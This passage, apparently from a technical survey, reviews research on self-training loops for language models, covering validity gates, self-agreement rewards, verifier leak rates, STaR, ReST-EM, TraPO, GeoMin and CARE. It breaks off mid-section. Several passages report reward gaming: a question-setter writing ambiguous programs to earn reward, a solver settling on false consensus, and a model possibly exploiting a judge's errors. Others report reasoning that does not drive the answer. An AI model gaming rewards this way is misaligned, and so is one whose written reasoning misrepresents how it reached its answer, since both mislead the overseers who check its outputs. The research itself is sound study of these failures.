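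A person can estimate the share of admitted items that are invalid by reading a sample of them, but estimating the leak rate also requires reading rejected items. In the first round of the example, someone who read 100 of each would expect to find about 8 invalid items among those admitted and 13 valid ones among those rejected. Across the whole round, these proportions correspond to 580 invalid items admitted and about 2,390 rejected, which gives a leak rate of about 20%. Finding 8 invalid items in 100 is compatible with a true share of 4% to 15%, so a sample of this size would reveal a rise to 33% but could easily miss a rise to 12%.

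Published error rates can understate the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports how two verifiers did on 500 answers from a mathematics model. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none. A model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. The paper gives the last figure as 33.6%, which is a share of all 500 answers. The 81 wrongly rejected answers were correct, so at most 419 were wrong, and the judge accepted at least 40% of the wrong answers. The rule-based checker's mistakes were less harmful. In one case it rejected 0.028672 because the key gave the same number as 448/15625.

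### Seven versions of one loop

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, compared the effects of the gate and the reward. Like Zhao and colleagues, they had a single model both write short Python programs and predict their output. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, started the loop with 32 seed tasks and ran it for up to 700 steps. The gate admitted a program only if it ran successfully twice with the same output. With the gate off, every response the software could parse entered the training pool.

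The solver had one of two rewards. The truthful reward was 1 if its answer matched the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise. The self-agreement reward was the share of the solver's 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The question-setter's reward was 1 minus the solver's pass rate over eight attempts. An attempt passed if it matched the interpreter's output in the truthful version, or the output the question-setter claimed for its program in the self-agreement version.

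Python programs can have ambiguous outputs, and the model had already seen plenty of Python. To rule out these influences, the researchers repeated the experiment with a matching task in an artificial language. The language had 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and every accepted expression had exactly one value.

| Question-setter's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Twin accuracy |
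|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Truthful | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Truthful | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claimed answer | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Truthful | Truthful | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claimed answer | Truthful | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Truthful | Self-agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claimed answer | Self-agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on the Python task and 0.53 on the twin. With the gate, Python accuracy rose to between 0.67 and 0.71. Without it, accuracy never exceeded 0.007, whatever the reward. When the gate was on, giving the solver a self-agreement reward instead of a truthful one lowered Python accuracy by only four points. The runs with the gate also improved at predicting inputs and writing code, while those without it collapsed on both.

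Without the gate, even a truthful reward failed, because the question-setter had begun to write programs whose output depended on random ordering, decimal formatting or side effects. The interpreter's output for such a program is only one of several possibilities, so matching it is partly luck. The question-setter also earns a high reward when the pass rate is low, which encourages it to write more such programs.

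The paper's claim that no reward is enough without the gate holds for Python but not for the twin task. On the twin, when the solver's reward was truthful, accuracy stayed near its starting level without the gate, because the language itself guaranteed what the gate would have checked. The twin test had only 150 problems, so each score has a sampling error of about four points, which is larger than the difference between 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 with it. Pu and colleagues also used a single model and reported one score per configuration, with no spread across repeated runs.

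The gate in this study is a program. People wrote its rule once and read none of the generated items, so the result doesn't measure how well human reviewers would do. The gate also depends on an interpreter, and most questions in ordinary language have no equally strict check. The gate can still admit nondeterministic programs. One with two equally likely outputs passes a two-run test half the time and would pass a five-run test one time in 16.

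### Why self-agreement favours ambiguous problems

In Python, print({"fig", "pear"}) can put either word first, and the order may change between runs. No prediction is reliably right, but the solver's attempts can still agree. Suppose 10 of 16 attempts predict that "fig" comes first. Each of those gets a reward of 10/16, or 0.625, and the other six get 0.375. Training then favours "fig" until all 16 attempts agree and get the full reward.

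By contrast, attempts at a difficult calculation with one correct result contain different slips, so they might split into groups of six, five and five, with a reward of 0.375 for the largest group and 0.3125 for the other two. Attempts can agree on the order of two words through habit alone, without the skill needed to agree on the calculation. Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a false consensus, bad items earned high rewards and did substantial harm.

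The gap between the solver's self-reward and its true accuracy measures the problem. If all 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, the self-reward is 1, the accuracy is 0 and the gap is 1. In both Python runs with a self-agreement reward and no gate, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps. Once all attempts agree, the reward no longer pushes the model in any direction, so it can't move the model back towards correct answers.

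The Python run reached this state sooner when the question-setter had access to the truth, which Pu and colleagues call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a question-setter with this access writes cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts converge quickly. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their point that the solver's attempts agree most easily on ambiguous programs.

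The reward formula suggests another explanation. Once the solver agrees on wrong answers, its true pass rate falls to zero, and a truthful question-setter gets the full reward for the problems that produce those answers. A question-setter that uses its own claimed answer may make the same mistake as the solver, because they share weights. The measured pass rate is then high, so the question-setter gets little reward for those problems. The paper has no experiment that separates these explanations. On the twin task, the run with the truthful question-setter ended with higher accuracy (0.38 against 0.18), so the paradox may not be general.

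Self-agreement was stable behind a gate, yet He and colleagues saw majority-vote training collapse on thousands of human-written mathematics problems, most of which would presumably have passed a validity check. One possible reason is that Qwen3's most common prediction for a short program is usually right. Another is that the solver mostly trained on old problems, since fewer than 1% of the question-setter's proposals entered the pool late in training with the strict gate. He and colleagues found that training on small, repeated sets was stable. Either way, a validity gate alone shouldn't be expected to make every majority-vote loop safe.

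The shortage of new problems also limited learning. In the fully truthful run with the gate, accuracy rose quickly until step 160, more slowly until step 440, and then levelled off. Pu and colleagues attribute the small number of admitted problems to the difficulty limits and suggest occasionally adding outside tasks. Human-made seeds could serve this purpose.

### How much can leak through

Pu and colleagues then admitted each failed program with a fixed probability, called the leak rate, of 0, 5, 10, 20, 40, 70 or 100%. They used self-agreement for the solver and the question-setter's own answers.

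At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between self-reward and true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate problems of the same type barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%. The damage was less obvious in a broader average that included other types of problem. At a leak rate of 40%, this average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at 70%.

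The gap is therefore an early warning, but measuring it requires correct answers to some of the training problems. An interpreter can supply these for code, but in other subjects people may have to label a sample. The check set should also include problems like those the loop generates, scored separately, because a broad average can hide a complete failure on them.

With fixed questions, a verifier can be much less accurate than this before training becomes harmful. Pu and colleagues cite a proof by Rad and others that harm begins when the verifier accepts invalid items as often as valid ones. In self-play, the loop had collapsed at a leak rate of 40%, even though the gate still passed every valid program and rejected most of the invalid ones. Bad items in self-play also change what the question-setter writes next, so errors lead to more errors.

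These thresholds shouldn't be treated as safety limits. The filter in the worked example also leaks 20%, but the harm depends on how many invalid items reach the filter, and that number can grow. One of the paper's results also suggests a narrower margin. When the researchers switched from a strict gate to a 5% leak after 150 steps, accuracy matched the strict run until step 400 but fell to 0.420 by step 450, against 0.674 with the strict gate. Yet a 5% leak from the start had barely reduced accuracy. Either relaxing the gate late is more dangerous, or results vary a lot between runs, and repeated runs would be needed to find out which.

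### Filtering solutions against an answer key

Developers filtered solutions before they had self-play loops that wrote their own questions. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with ten human-written worked examples and thousands of questions with known answers. A model with six billion weights wrote reasoning and an answer for each question, and the program kept the reasoning only if the answer matched the known answer. When the model failed, it tried again with the correct answer as a hint. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on all the reasoning that passed, then used the improved model to write the next batch. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to answer without reasoning.

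In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) scaled up this approach with Google's PaLM 2 models and called their method ReST-EM. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 coding problems. The researchers used answer keys or test cases to remove incorrect solutions, then kept at most ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set. Like Zelikman and colleagues, they fine-tuned the original model afresh in each round, which limits how far the model can drift.

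Fine-tuning once on three times as many mathematics solutions gave a score of 40.3%, slightly below the 41.9% reached after three rounds. In coding, most of the gain came in the first round, and the score fell in the second while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the coding set had fewer problems. This kind of filter only removes unacceptable solutions, so it can't prevent the model from learning a small set of problems too closely.

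### How little outside data is enough

Both methods learn nothing from a problem that the model never solves, unless they give it a hint. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) asked whether a poor outside source of answers could help with such problems. In their procedure, the model attempts each problem several times and an exact checker keeps the correct solutions. The outside source then answers the problems the model failed to solve, getting at least a share β of them right. All its answers enter training unchecked, including the wrong ones.

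They prove that the final model's error is at most ε, with high probability, if the number of rounds T satisfies

T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

where α is the total weight of the outside answers in each round. The model also needs enough attempts per problem. Suppose the outside source is right one time in ten, α is 0.05 and the target error is 5%. For 7,000 problems, the theorem then calls for 58 rounds with 170 attempts per problem.

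The procedure works because the outside source solves at least a tenth of the remaining problems each round, so fewer than 10% of the original problems are left after 22 rounds. Its wrong answers stay in the data, but their combined weight per round is fixed. Each correct answer that the model learns to reproduce re-enters the data at full weight in every later round and eventually outweighs the wrong ones.

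These guarantees allow very weak outside data, but they assume a checker that never makes mistakes and a model that fits its training data perfectly. They also assume that the outside source keeps its success rate as the remaining problems get harder. Amin and colleagues point out that human labellers would probably do worse once the easy problems were gone, though people who corrected the latest model's nearly correct answers might keep up.

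The researchers tested the idea with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The outside answers came from another copy of the starting model, not from people, and they used the answer key or test cases to control how many were right. The scores below are percentages on test problems, measured after five rounds except for the starting model and human-written solutions.

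| Training data | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9 | 25.8 |
| All generated solutions, unfiltered | 15.3 | 19.4 |
| Correct generated solutions only | 37.1 | 32.0 |
| Correct solutions, plus outside answers to random problems | 42.0 | 33.4 |
| Correct solutions, plus outside answers to failed problems | 44.6 | 32.8 |

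The filter made the largest difference. Without it, the model was worse on both tests after five rounds of training than at the start, while with it the model did at least as well as one trained on human-written solutions. Adding answers from an outside source to problems the model had failed raised the GSM8K score by another 7.5 points. Some of that gain may come from extra computing power, because the outside source contributed up to 56,000 additional attempts per round, as many as the model itself made. Using the outside source on failed problems rather than random ones added 2.6 points on GSM8K and nothing on MBPP.

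The experiments didn't test very poor outside data. In a separate version with weaker data, half the outside answers were still correct, and the model scored 43.8% on GSM8K. A source that is right one time in ten would satisfy the theorem, but whether it would help a real model is unknown.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses pass an answer-key filter, and a random guess on a question with five choices is right 20% of the time. If a model can solve 40% of the questions and guesses the rest, it gets another 12% right by luck. The filter then keeps 52 of every 100 solutions, and 23% of those are guesses. Repeated attempts make this worse, because a question the model can only guess at has an 83% chance of producing at least one lucky solution in eight attempts.

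When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more solutions with more randomness, correct answers with incorrect reasoning became much more common, and in arithmetic the written steps gradually became meaningless. Hints can have a similar effect, because a model that already has the answer can invent a justification for it. Zelikman and colleagues still found hints helpful overall, with accuracy on CommonsenseQA rising from 68.8% to 72.5%. Singh and colleagues left hints out because in early trials they led to many more solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning.

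Reinforcement learning with an answer key has a related weakness. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a model with three billion weights on 40 reasoning tasks. To test whether the reasoning affected the answer, they cut it off at successive points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. They also tested whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Training improved accuracy, but the reasoning had less effect on the answer on 19 tasks and became harder to check on 17. After training, cutting the reasoning short hardly changed the answer on 18 tasks, which suggests that the model had settled on the answer before writing any reasoning.

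On tasks where the reasoning had little effect, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The answers could still be correct, but a person who reads the reasoning to judge whether a solution is sound may learn little about how the model reached it.

Supervised fine-tuning on a small set of high-quality worked solutions before reinforcement learning substantially improved both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also improved them, without requiring worked solutions or reducing accuracy. But one of the measures depends on a second model's judgement, and the model being trained might learn to exploit that judge's errors over long training. Chen and colleagues describe another option, scoring each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. Having people label the steps is expensive, and much of the research on this method is therefore about automating the labelling.

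## Which answers to label when only a few can be labelled

Suppose a team has 10,000 mathematics problems without answers and can label only 1,000 of them. It could label a random 1,000 and train on majority votes for the rest. It could label a set chosen in advance and use it to decide which majority votes to trust on the other problems. Or it could start training and request labels along the way for the problems where a wrong vote would harm training most.

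The experiments below simulate this choice using datasets that already have answer keys. The researchers hid most of the answers and revealed a few, so each "label" is indirect human input that is available instantly and is nearly always right. The results show how many answers a method needs, but not how the delays and mistakes of human annotators would affect it.

### Random labels do little while bad votes remain

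Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with correct answers for a random 20% of problems and majority votes for the other 80%. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 22.9 for the model with 1.7 billion weights, 32.2 for the one with four billion and 35.5 for the one with eight billion. With votes alone, the scores were 23.2, 32.0 and 36.5. The labels gave almost no benefit, and training still collapsed.

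*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on 1,000 labelled problems gave an average of 39.4. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems, with majority votes in place of labels, gave 39.2.

If 4,000 of the team's 10,000 votes are wrong, labelling a random 20% of the problems corrects about 800 of the wrong votes. The other 3,200 stay in training, and 40% of the votes on the unlabelled problems are still wrong.

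Wang and colleagues' model did better when they trained it only on the problems picked at random for labelling than when they also included the votes. The same was true of every other selection method they tried this with. A team that can't tell good votes from bad ones may therefore do best to leave them all out, and a labelling method has to decide which problems to label and which unlabelled ones to use.

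### TraPO: judging a vote by its history

TraPO, from December 2025, starts with a random set of labelled problems that stays fixed. It uses these problems to identify a pattern of successful learning, then looks for unlabelled problems that match it.

The program records the pass rate of every problem in each epoch, or pass through the data. It marks attempts at a labelled problem against the answer key and attempts at an unlabelled problem against the majority vote. Suppose the average pass rate on labelled problems rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 over four epochs. An unlabelled problem with pass rates of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 has a very similar history, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, so TraPO would accept its majority vote. The program uses cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two histories and ignores their overall height.

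For the first several epochs, only the labelled problems change the weights. The model still attempts the unlabelled ones, but agreeing with the vote earns no reward. Any rise in agreement on an unlabelled problem during this warm-up must therefore come from what the model learned on the labelled problems, which is probably why the warm-up matters. The average score was 39.2 with a warm-up of two epochs, 42.6 with five and 43.1 with eight. Once training on the selected votes begins, rising agreement could again come from the model reinforcing its own answers.

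As printed, TraPO's selection rule seems to accept nearly every unlabelled problem. It takes the 10% with the best match, plus any whose similarity exceeds a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. Pass rates are never negative, so almost any two histories are fairly similar by this measure. A problem whose pass rate fell from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.4 and then 0.2 would score 0.67 against the rising average above and be accepted. Yet lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the average score from 42.6 to 39.4, which would be odd if nearly every problem passed at both settings. The program may compute similarity differently from the formula, so anyone reproducing TraPO should check the published code.

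The table shows TraPO's average over six mathematics benchmarks for different amounts of data and shares of labelled problems.

| Problems in total | 12.5% labelled | 25% labelled | 50% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 39.1 |
| 2,000 | 40.7 | 41.0 | 41.5 |
| 4,000 | 41.7 | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| 16,000 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 45.9 |

Differences of less than a point mean little. Three runs with the data in different orders varied by about 0.4 points, and in the top row, 500 labels did worse than 125.

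For a team with a fixed budget, the useful comparison is between results with the same number of labels. With 500 labels, the score rose from 39.1 with 500 unlabelled problems to 41.0 with 1,500 and 41.7 with 3,500. With 2,000 labels, it rose from 43.8 with 2,000 unlabelled problems to 44.1 with 14,000. A larger unlabelled pool therefore helped more with 500 labels than with 2,000.

Yang and colleagues also report that TraPO, with 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, averages 45.6, against 45.5 for full supervision on 45,000 labelled problems. They claim that TraPO wins "on all benchmarks", but it is behind on AIME 2024 and AMC and level on Minerva, another mathematics benchmark. The 45,000-problem result comes from an earlier paper, and the training schedules differ. By Yang and colleagues' timings, a supervised run on 4,000 problems took about five times as long per problem as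 one on 45,000. They connect the result to earlier findings that many epochs on a small set can beat a few epochs on a large one.

A fairer test uses the same 4,000 problems throughout. The model scored 43.1 with all of them labelled and 39.4 with only 1,000 labelled problems. Adding TraPO's selection from the 3,000 unlabelled problems raised the lower score to 42.6, recovering 3.2 of the 3.7 points lost by not labelling them.

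The labelled and unlabelled problems don't have to come from the same subject. With 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled problems from other subjects, TraPO averaged 41.0 in mathematics and 56.9 on three general benchmarks. Labelling all 2,000 problems gave 41.9 and 57.8.

### GeoMin: judging a vote by the model's internal state

*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several of TraPO's developers, argues that TraPO is too cautious. In its measurements, 81.8% of the votes TraPO accepted were correct, but TraPO accepted only 12.3% of the correct votes available. Many good problems fail to match the average pass-rate history of the labelled problems, because that average rises smoothly while the pass rate on a single problem fluctuates.

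GeoMin, published in June 2026, instead uses the model's hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text so far at each layer of the network. It takes the hidden state at the last token of each attempt and keeps only its direction. It then fits one distribution to the directions from correct attempts at labelled problems and another to those from incorrect attempts. Both are von Mises–Fisher distributions, which resemble a bell curve on the surface of a sphere.

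The program then scores each unlabelled problem:

s = (1/G) Σ σₖ (ρₖ,correct − ρₖ,incorrect)

Here G is the number of attempts, and ρ measures how well an attempt fits each distribution, summed over the tenth of layers that best separate correct from incorrect attempts. σ is +1 for an attempt that agrees with the vote and −1 for one that doesn't. A high score means that the majority attempts resemble correct ones and the others resemble incorrect ones. Suppose five of eight attempts agree, each fitting the "correct" distribution better by 0.4, and the other three each fit the "incorrect" one better by 0.2. The score is (5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2) / 8, or 0.325. If each attempt instead fit the other distribution better by the same amount, the score would be −0.325, and the majority would probably be wrong.

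So that nobody has to choose a cutoff by hand, the program fits two bell curves to the scores, one for high scores and one for low. It keeps each problem that has more than a 50% chance of belonging to the higher curve.

The starting model's internal states point in much the same directions for correct and incorrect attempts, so the first 100 of 400 training steps use only labelled problems. During these steps, the program triples the advantages on any problem where an incorrect attempt looks more like a correct one than some correct attempt does. This concentrates training on the problems where the internal states least clearly separate correct attempts from incorrect ones.

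GeoMin accepted 88.5% of the correct votes, and 89.5% of the votes it accepted were correct. If 600 of 1,000 votes were correct, at these rates TraPO would accept about 74 correct votes and 16 wrong ones, while GeoMin would accept about 531 correct and 62 wrong. GeoMin is a little more accurate and finds about seven times as many usable problems.

### Did GeoMin beat full supervision?

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on hard mathematics problems. With 10% of the labels, GeoMin averaged 47.9 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for full supervision. On three general benchmarks, it averaged 69.5, compared with 70.0 for full supervision. Its mathematics average was 44.2 with 1% of the labels, 46.9 with 5% and 48.4 with 20%.

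GeoMin's lead is small, at 0.6 points over all nine benchmarks. It led on four of the six mathematics benchmarks and one of the three general ones. The main results include no measure of how much repeated runs would vary.

A bigger concern is that the fully supervised run used ordinary GRPO, without the extra weight on confusing problems. That weighting needs only labels, so it could have helped the supervised run too. An ablation suggests that this matters. Without the stage that adds unlabelled problems, GeoMin's mathematics score fell by 1.7 points to about 46.2, which is within half a point of full supervision despite training on only the labelled 10%.

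The fixed length of the runs may explain part of this. In 400 steps with 128 problems per step, the model sees about 51,000 problems, counting repeats. When the labelled set is ten times as large, the model sees each problem a tenth as often. Full supervision might pull ahead in a longer run.

Two further runs, one applying ordinary GRPO to the labelled 10% alone and one applying GeoMin's weighting to the fully labelled set, would settle most of this. Without them, the results support only the conclusion that 10% of the labels can be about as good as all of them in a run of this length. They don't show that unlabelled problems are as useful as labelled ones.

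GeoMin needs access to the model's hidden states, so it can't be used on models that developers can reach only through a company's interface. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a model will need a longer first stage if its hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones poorly at the start.

### CARE: requesting labels during training

In TraPO and GeoMin, the labelled problems are a random sample. CARE, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, chooses during training which problems to label, using two small neural networks called classifiers.

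The model attempts each problem in a batch several times and takes a vote. The program describes each problem by the attempts' lengths and final hidden states, the share of attempts that produced a usable answer, and how the answers divide into groups. The first classifier uses this description to estimate the probability that the vote is correct. The program keeps the problems with the most reliable votes and trains on those votes, multiplying each advantage by the estimated probability. With a probability of 0.9, an advantage of +0.77 becomes +0.70.

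The other problems go to the second classifier, which estimates how much a correct label would change the update. The program requests labels for the problems with the highest estimates, up to the budget, and drops the rest from that update. The new labels are also used to train both classifiers, so they can become more accurate as the model changes.

The four-billion-weight model did best when the program kept the most reliable 25% of votes. With a labelling budget of 20%, the program then trains on 25 votes and 20 labels for every 100 problems and drops the other 55.

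This design may miss votes that the first classifier trusted by mistake. As Wang and colleagues describe the procedure, all the labels go to problems that the classifier distrusted, so they provide little evidence about such mistakes. Using a small share of the labels on randomly chosen problems would provide some.

### What a label is worth

Wang and colleagues measure the value of a label by comparing two sets of GRPO advantages, one computed from the correct answer (A) and one from the vote (Ã). The value is the distance between them:

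s = √( Σ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)² )

They call this the corrective advantage gap. If the vote is right, the two sets are identical and the gap is zero.

If five of eight attempts share a wrong answer, training on the vote gives those five +0.77 each and the other three −1.29 each, as in the multiplication example. If two of those three are in fact correct, training on the true label gives them +1.73 each and the six wrong attempts −0.58 each. Switching from the vote to the true label therefore changes each of the five popular mistakes by 1.35, each correct attempt by 3.02 and the remaining wrong attempt by 0.71. The square root of the sum of the squared changes is about 5.28.

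If none of the eight attempts is correct, the true label gives every attempt a reward of 0, so every advantage is also 0. The gap is then the size of the false update, √8 or about 2.83. The table gives the gap for wrong majorities of different sizes.

| Attempts sharing the wrong answer | No attempt correct | 1 correct | 2 correct | 3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 2.83 | 4.88 | 5.28 | 5.66 |
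| 6 of 8 | 2.83 | 5.15 | 5.66 | – |
| 7 of 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 | – | – |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – | – | – |

The best problems to label are those where the majority answer is wrong but the model sometimes finds the right one. The gap is largest, at 5.66, when every attempt outside the majority is correct, because training on the majority vote then pushes every attempt in exactly the wrong direction.

Wang and colleagues prove that a larger gap lowers the upper limit on how closely the false update can align with the true one. In the simplest case, where attempts affect the weights equally and independently, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is 1 − s²/(2G), where s is the gap and G is the number of attempts. For a gap of 5.28 and eight attempts, this is about −0.75, so the false update would mostly undo the true one. The formula doesn't apply when no attempt is correct, because the true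 update is then zero and has no direction.

Choosing the problems on which the model seems most uncertain can waste labels. When seven of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer and the eighth is correct, the model looks confident, but a label is as valuable as it can be by this measure. A problem whose eight attempts all differ may be too hard. When Wang and colleagues used the 20% budget to label the problems with the most scattered answers, the models scored 22.5, 31.5 and 36.9, no better overall than with random labels.

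But labelling every seven-to-one vote would be wasteful too, because most of those votes are probably right. If 90% are right, the average gap is at most 0.1 × 5.66, or about 0.57. Suppose 40% of five-to-three votes are wrong, and half of those wrong votes have two correct attempts while the other half have none. The average gap for five-to-three votes is then 0.4 × (5.28 + 2.83) / 2, or 1.62. The program therefore needs to estimate how reliable each vote is before the measure is useful.

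CARE can't compute the true gap before it has the label. The size of the majority is known, so the second classifier only has to predict how many of the other attempts are correct. For a five-to-three vote, it might predict a 50% chance that none of the other three are correct, a 30% chance that one is and a 20% chance that two are. The expected gap is then 0.5 × 2.83 + 0.3 × 4.88 + 0.2 × 5.28, or 3.93.

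For problems that the model never solves, even 2.83 is too high, because dropping such a problem has the same effect as labelling it and takes no labelling effort. Labelling it is worthwhile only if the team will use the answer in another way, for example as the hint in STaR.

When every attempt at a problem gives the same answer, all the attempts get the same reward and GRPO makes no update, so the gap is zero even if the answer is wrong. Once self-confirmation has made every attempt give the same wrong answer, a label for that problem can no longer correct the model through GRPO, so the label has to come earlier, while some attempts still disagree.

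### CARE's results at a 20% budget

The table shows the average over six mathematics benchmarks. All methods between votes alone and full supervision used correct answers for 20% of the problems.

| Method | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes alone | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random labels, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
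| Largest true gaps labelled, votes for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Full supervision | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE closed 71% of the gap between votes alone and full supervision for the smallest model, 55% for the middle one and 88% for the largest. It matched full supervision for the smallest model once the budget reached 40%.

The method in the fourth row used the entire answer key to find the 20% of problems where labels were most valuable, yet it did worse than CARE, which had to estimate where those problems were. It kept every remaining vote in training, including many wrong ones, while CARE dropped the votes it flagged as unreliable. A good part of CARE's lead therefore comes from dropping votes. When Wang and colleagues removed the votes from the competing methods as well, those methods improved, and CARE beat most of them but not all. The choice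 of problems to label still matters, since CARE did worse when it labelled a random selection of the problems it had flagged.

Wang and colleagues score each run by the best saved version of the model, so a run that peaks and then collapses is scored at its peak. Random labelling would look worse if they scored the final model. Finding the best version also requires a labelled validation set, and the 20% budget doesn't include those labels.

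The budget limits label requests to 20% of the problems in an average batch, but training made two passes through the data. If the second pass requested labels for different problems from the first, the program would have used answers for up to 40% of the training set.

These papers don't compare CARE directly with TraPO or GeoMin. Wang and colleagues represent earlier semi-supervised methods, including TraPO, with a baseline that labels randomly chosen answers and uses votes for the rest. This baseline omits TraPO's step for choosing which votes to trust, so it provides little evidence of how TraPO itself would perform. Zhu and colleagues compare GeoMin with TraPO but not with CARE.

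### Do a few labels teach the model or bring out what it knows?

Most of the improvement in these experiments needed no labels. In TraPO's tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.0 before training, 38.3 with the best label-free method and 45.5 with full supervision, so the label-free method achieved 73% of the gain from full supervision. Comparing a model trained with 1,000 labels, or even 40,000, against the starting model can therefore make the labels look far more effective than they are.

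One explanation is that training brings out abilities the model already has. Yang and colleagues describe label-free methods as ways to elicit reasoning that the model acquired from its original training text. The contrast between models supports this view. In one experiment, fully supervised training on 2,000 labelled problems raised the Qwen model's mathematics average by 22.9 points, from 19.0 to 41.9, but raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by only 3.1 points, from 17.1 to 20.2. If most of the new skill came from the labels, the two models should have gained more similar amounts.

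Better formatting may also explain part of the gain. In the CARE experiments, the model with 4 billion weights initially scored slightly below the one with 1.7 billion, and nine points below it on MATH-500. After full supervision, the larger model was 14 points ahead on average. The larger model is unlikely to have been worse at mathematics, so its low initial score probably reflects unfinished or badly formatted answers.

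This means that a labelling method should be compared with votes alone and with the same labels alone. Labels may still teach the model something. Full supervision kept a lead of about seven points over the best label-free method in TraPO's tests, and correct answers can reinforce solutions that the model finds only rarely. A weaker model might also need far more than 2,000 problems before it learns much.

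Yang and colleagues found that labelled problems were a better guide to the unlabelled ones when supervised training worked well, and they recommend TraPO mainly for such cases. A team could check whether supervised training works well on its own problems by training on its first few hundred labels before it builds a system to select more.

### One framework for several methods

Scores are hard to compare across these papers because the models, datasets and training lengths differ. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) puts seven methods, including TraPO, GeoMin and majority voting but not CARE, into one software framework. The seven share the same model, data loading, GRPO code and evaluation as far as the methods allow.

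The framework separates three decisions that the individual methods tend to mix. Before training, a team can decide which problems to discard, which to label and which to train on without labels. During training, it can build rewards for the unlabelled problems, for example from votes. It can then check those rewards against new evidence, as TraPO does with pass rates and GeoMin does with hidden states. A team can combine a selection rule from one method with a check from another.

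Yang and colleagues report that one configuration beat full supervision with 10% of the labels, and another did so with 57.9% of the training data and labels for 29.3%. The 10% result agrees with GeoMin's, but the two papers share lead authors, so it isn't independent confirmation.

They also tested the framework on three business tasks, where labels are more likely to require specialist judgement. With a fixed budget of 500 labels, selecting reliable votes improved the main measure on a credit-assignment task by up to 14 points. That is the best case, so a new user should expect less. In training for medical empathy, filtering by pass-rate history removed 28% of the examples and kept the result within 1.9 points of training on all of them. In safety training, 13% to 30.7% of the relevant data was enough to preserve the core safety measures.

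Many such tasks depend on preference judgements, in which a person picks the better of two replies. CARE's measure doesn't apply directly because neither reply has to be right or wrong. Wang and colleagues cite earlier methods that choose comparisons by the model's uncertainty or avoid replies that are too similar. The principle behind their own measure may still carry over, because a person's judgement changes the update most when it reverses the ranking the loop would have used, and changes it little when the two agree.

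### Spending a first budget

The active-selection procedure in DE-Venus suggests how to begin when none of the problems have labelled answers. It ranks all of them by the model's uncertainty, labels a small sample spread across that ranking, and uses those labels to decide how to treat the rest.

In a simple version, the team with 10,000 problems and 1,000 labels could have the model attempt every problem eight times, group the problems by how many attempts agree, and label 50 problems in each of four groups. If the most common answer is correct for 45 of the 50 problems in one group, the true accuracy for that group is probably between 78% and 97%. This range is narrow enough to separate reliable groups from unreliable ones, but too wide to rank groups with similar accuracy.

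These 200 labels also show how often another attempt was right when the majority was wrong, which determines how useful further labels are. Most of the remaining 800 labels should go to groups where this happens often. The team can train on majority votes from the reliable groups and leave out unlabelled problems from the others. Unanimous problems need no labels for training, but a few should be labelled for the check set.

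The votes may become less accurate as the model changes, which happened in R-Zero, so the team should keep some of the 800 labels to measure accuracy in each group again.

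## Training for many rounds under an imperfect judge

When the labelling budget runs out, many loops rely on a single judge, which may be a person, program or model, to decide in every round which outputs enter training. Random mistakes in one round may offset those in another, but if the judge errs in the same direction every time, each round moves the model further in that direction.

### Convergence to the judge's belief

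Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study this process in linear regression, where a model predicts a number y from inputs x. The true relationship is

y = xᵀθ* + ξ

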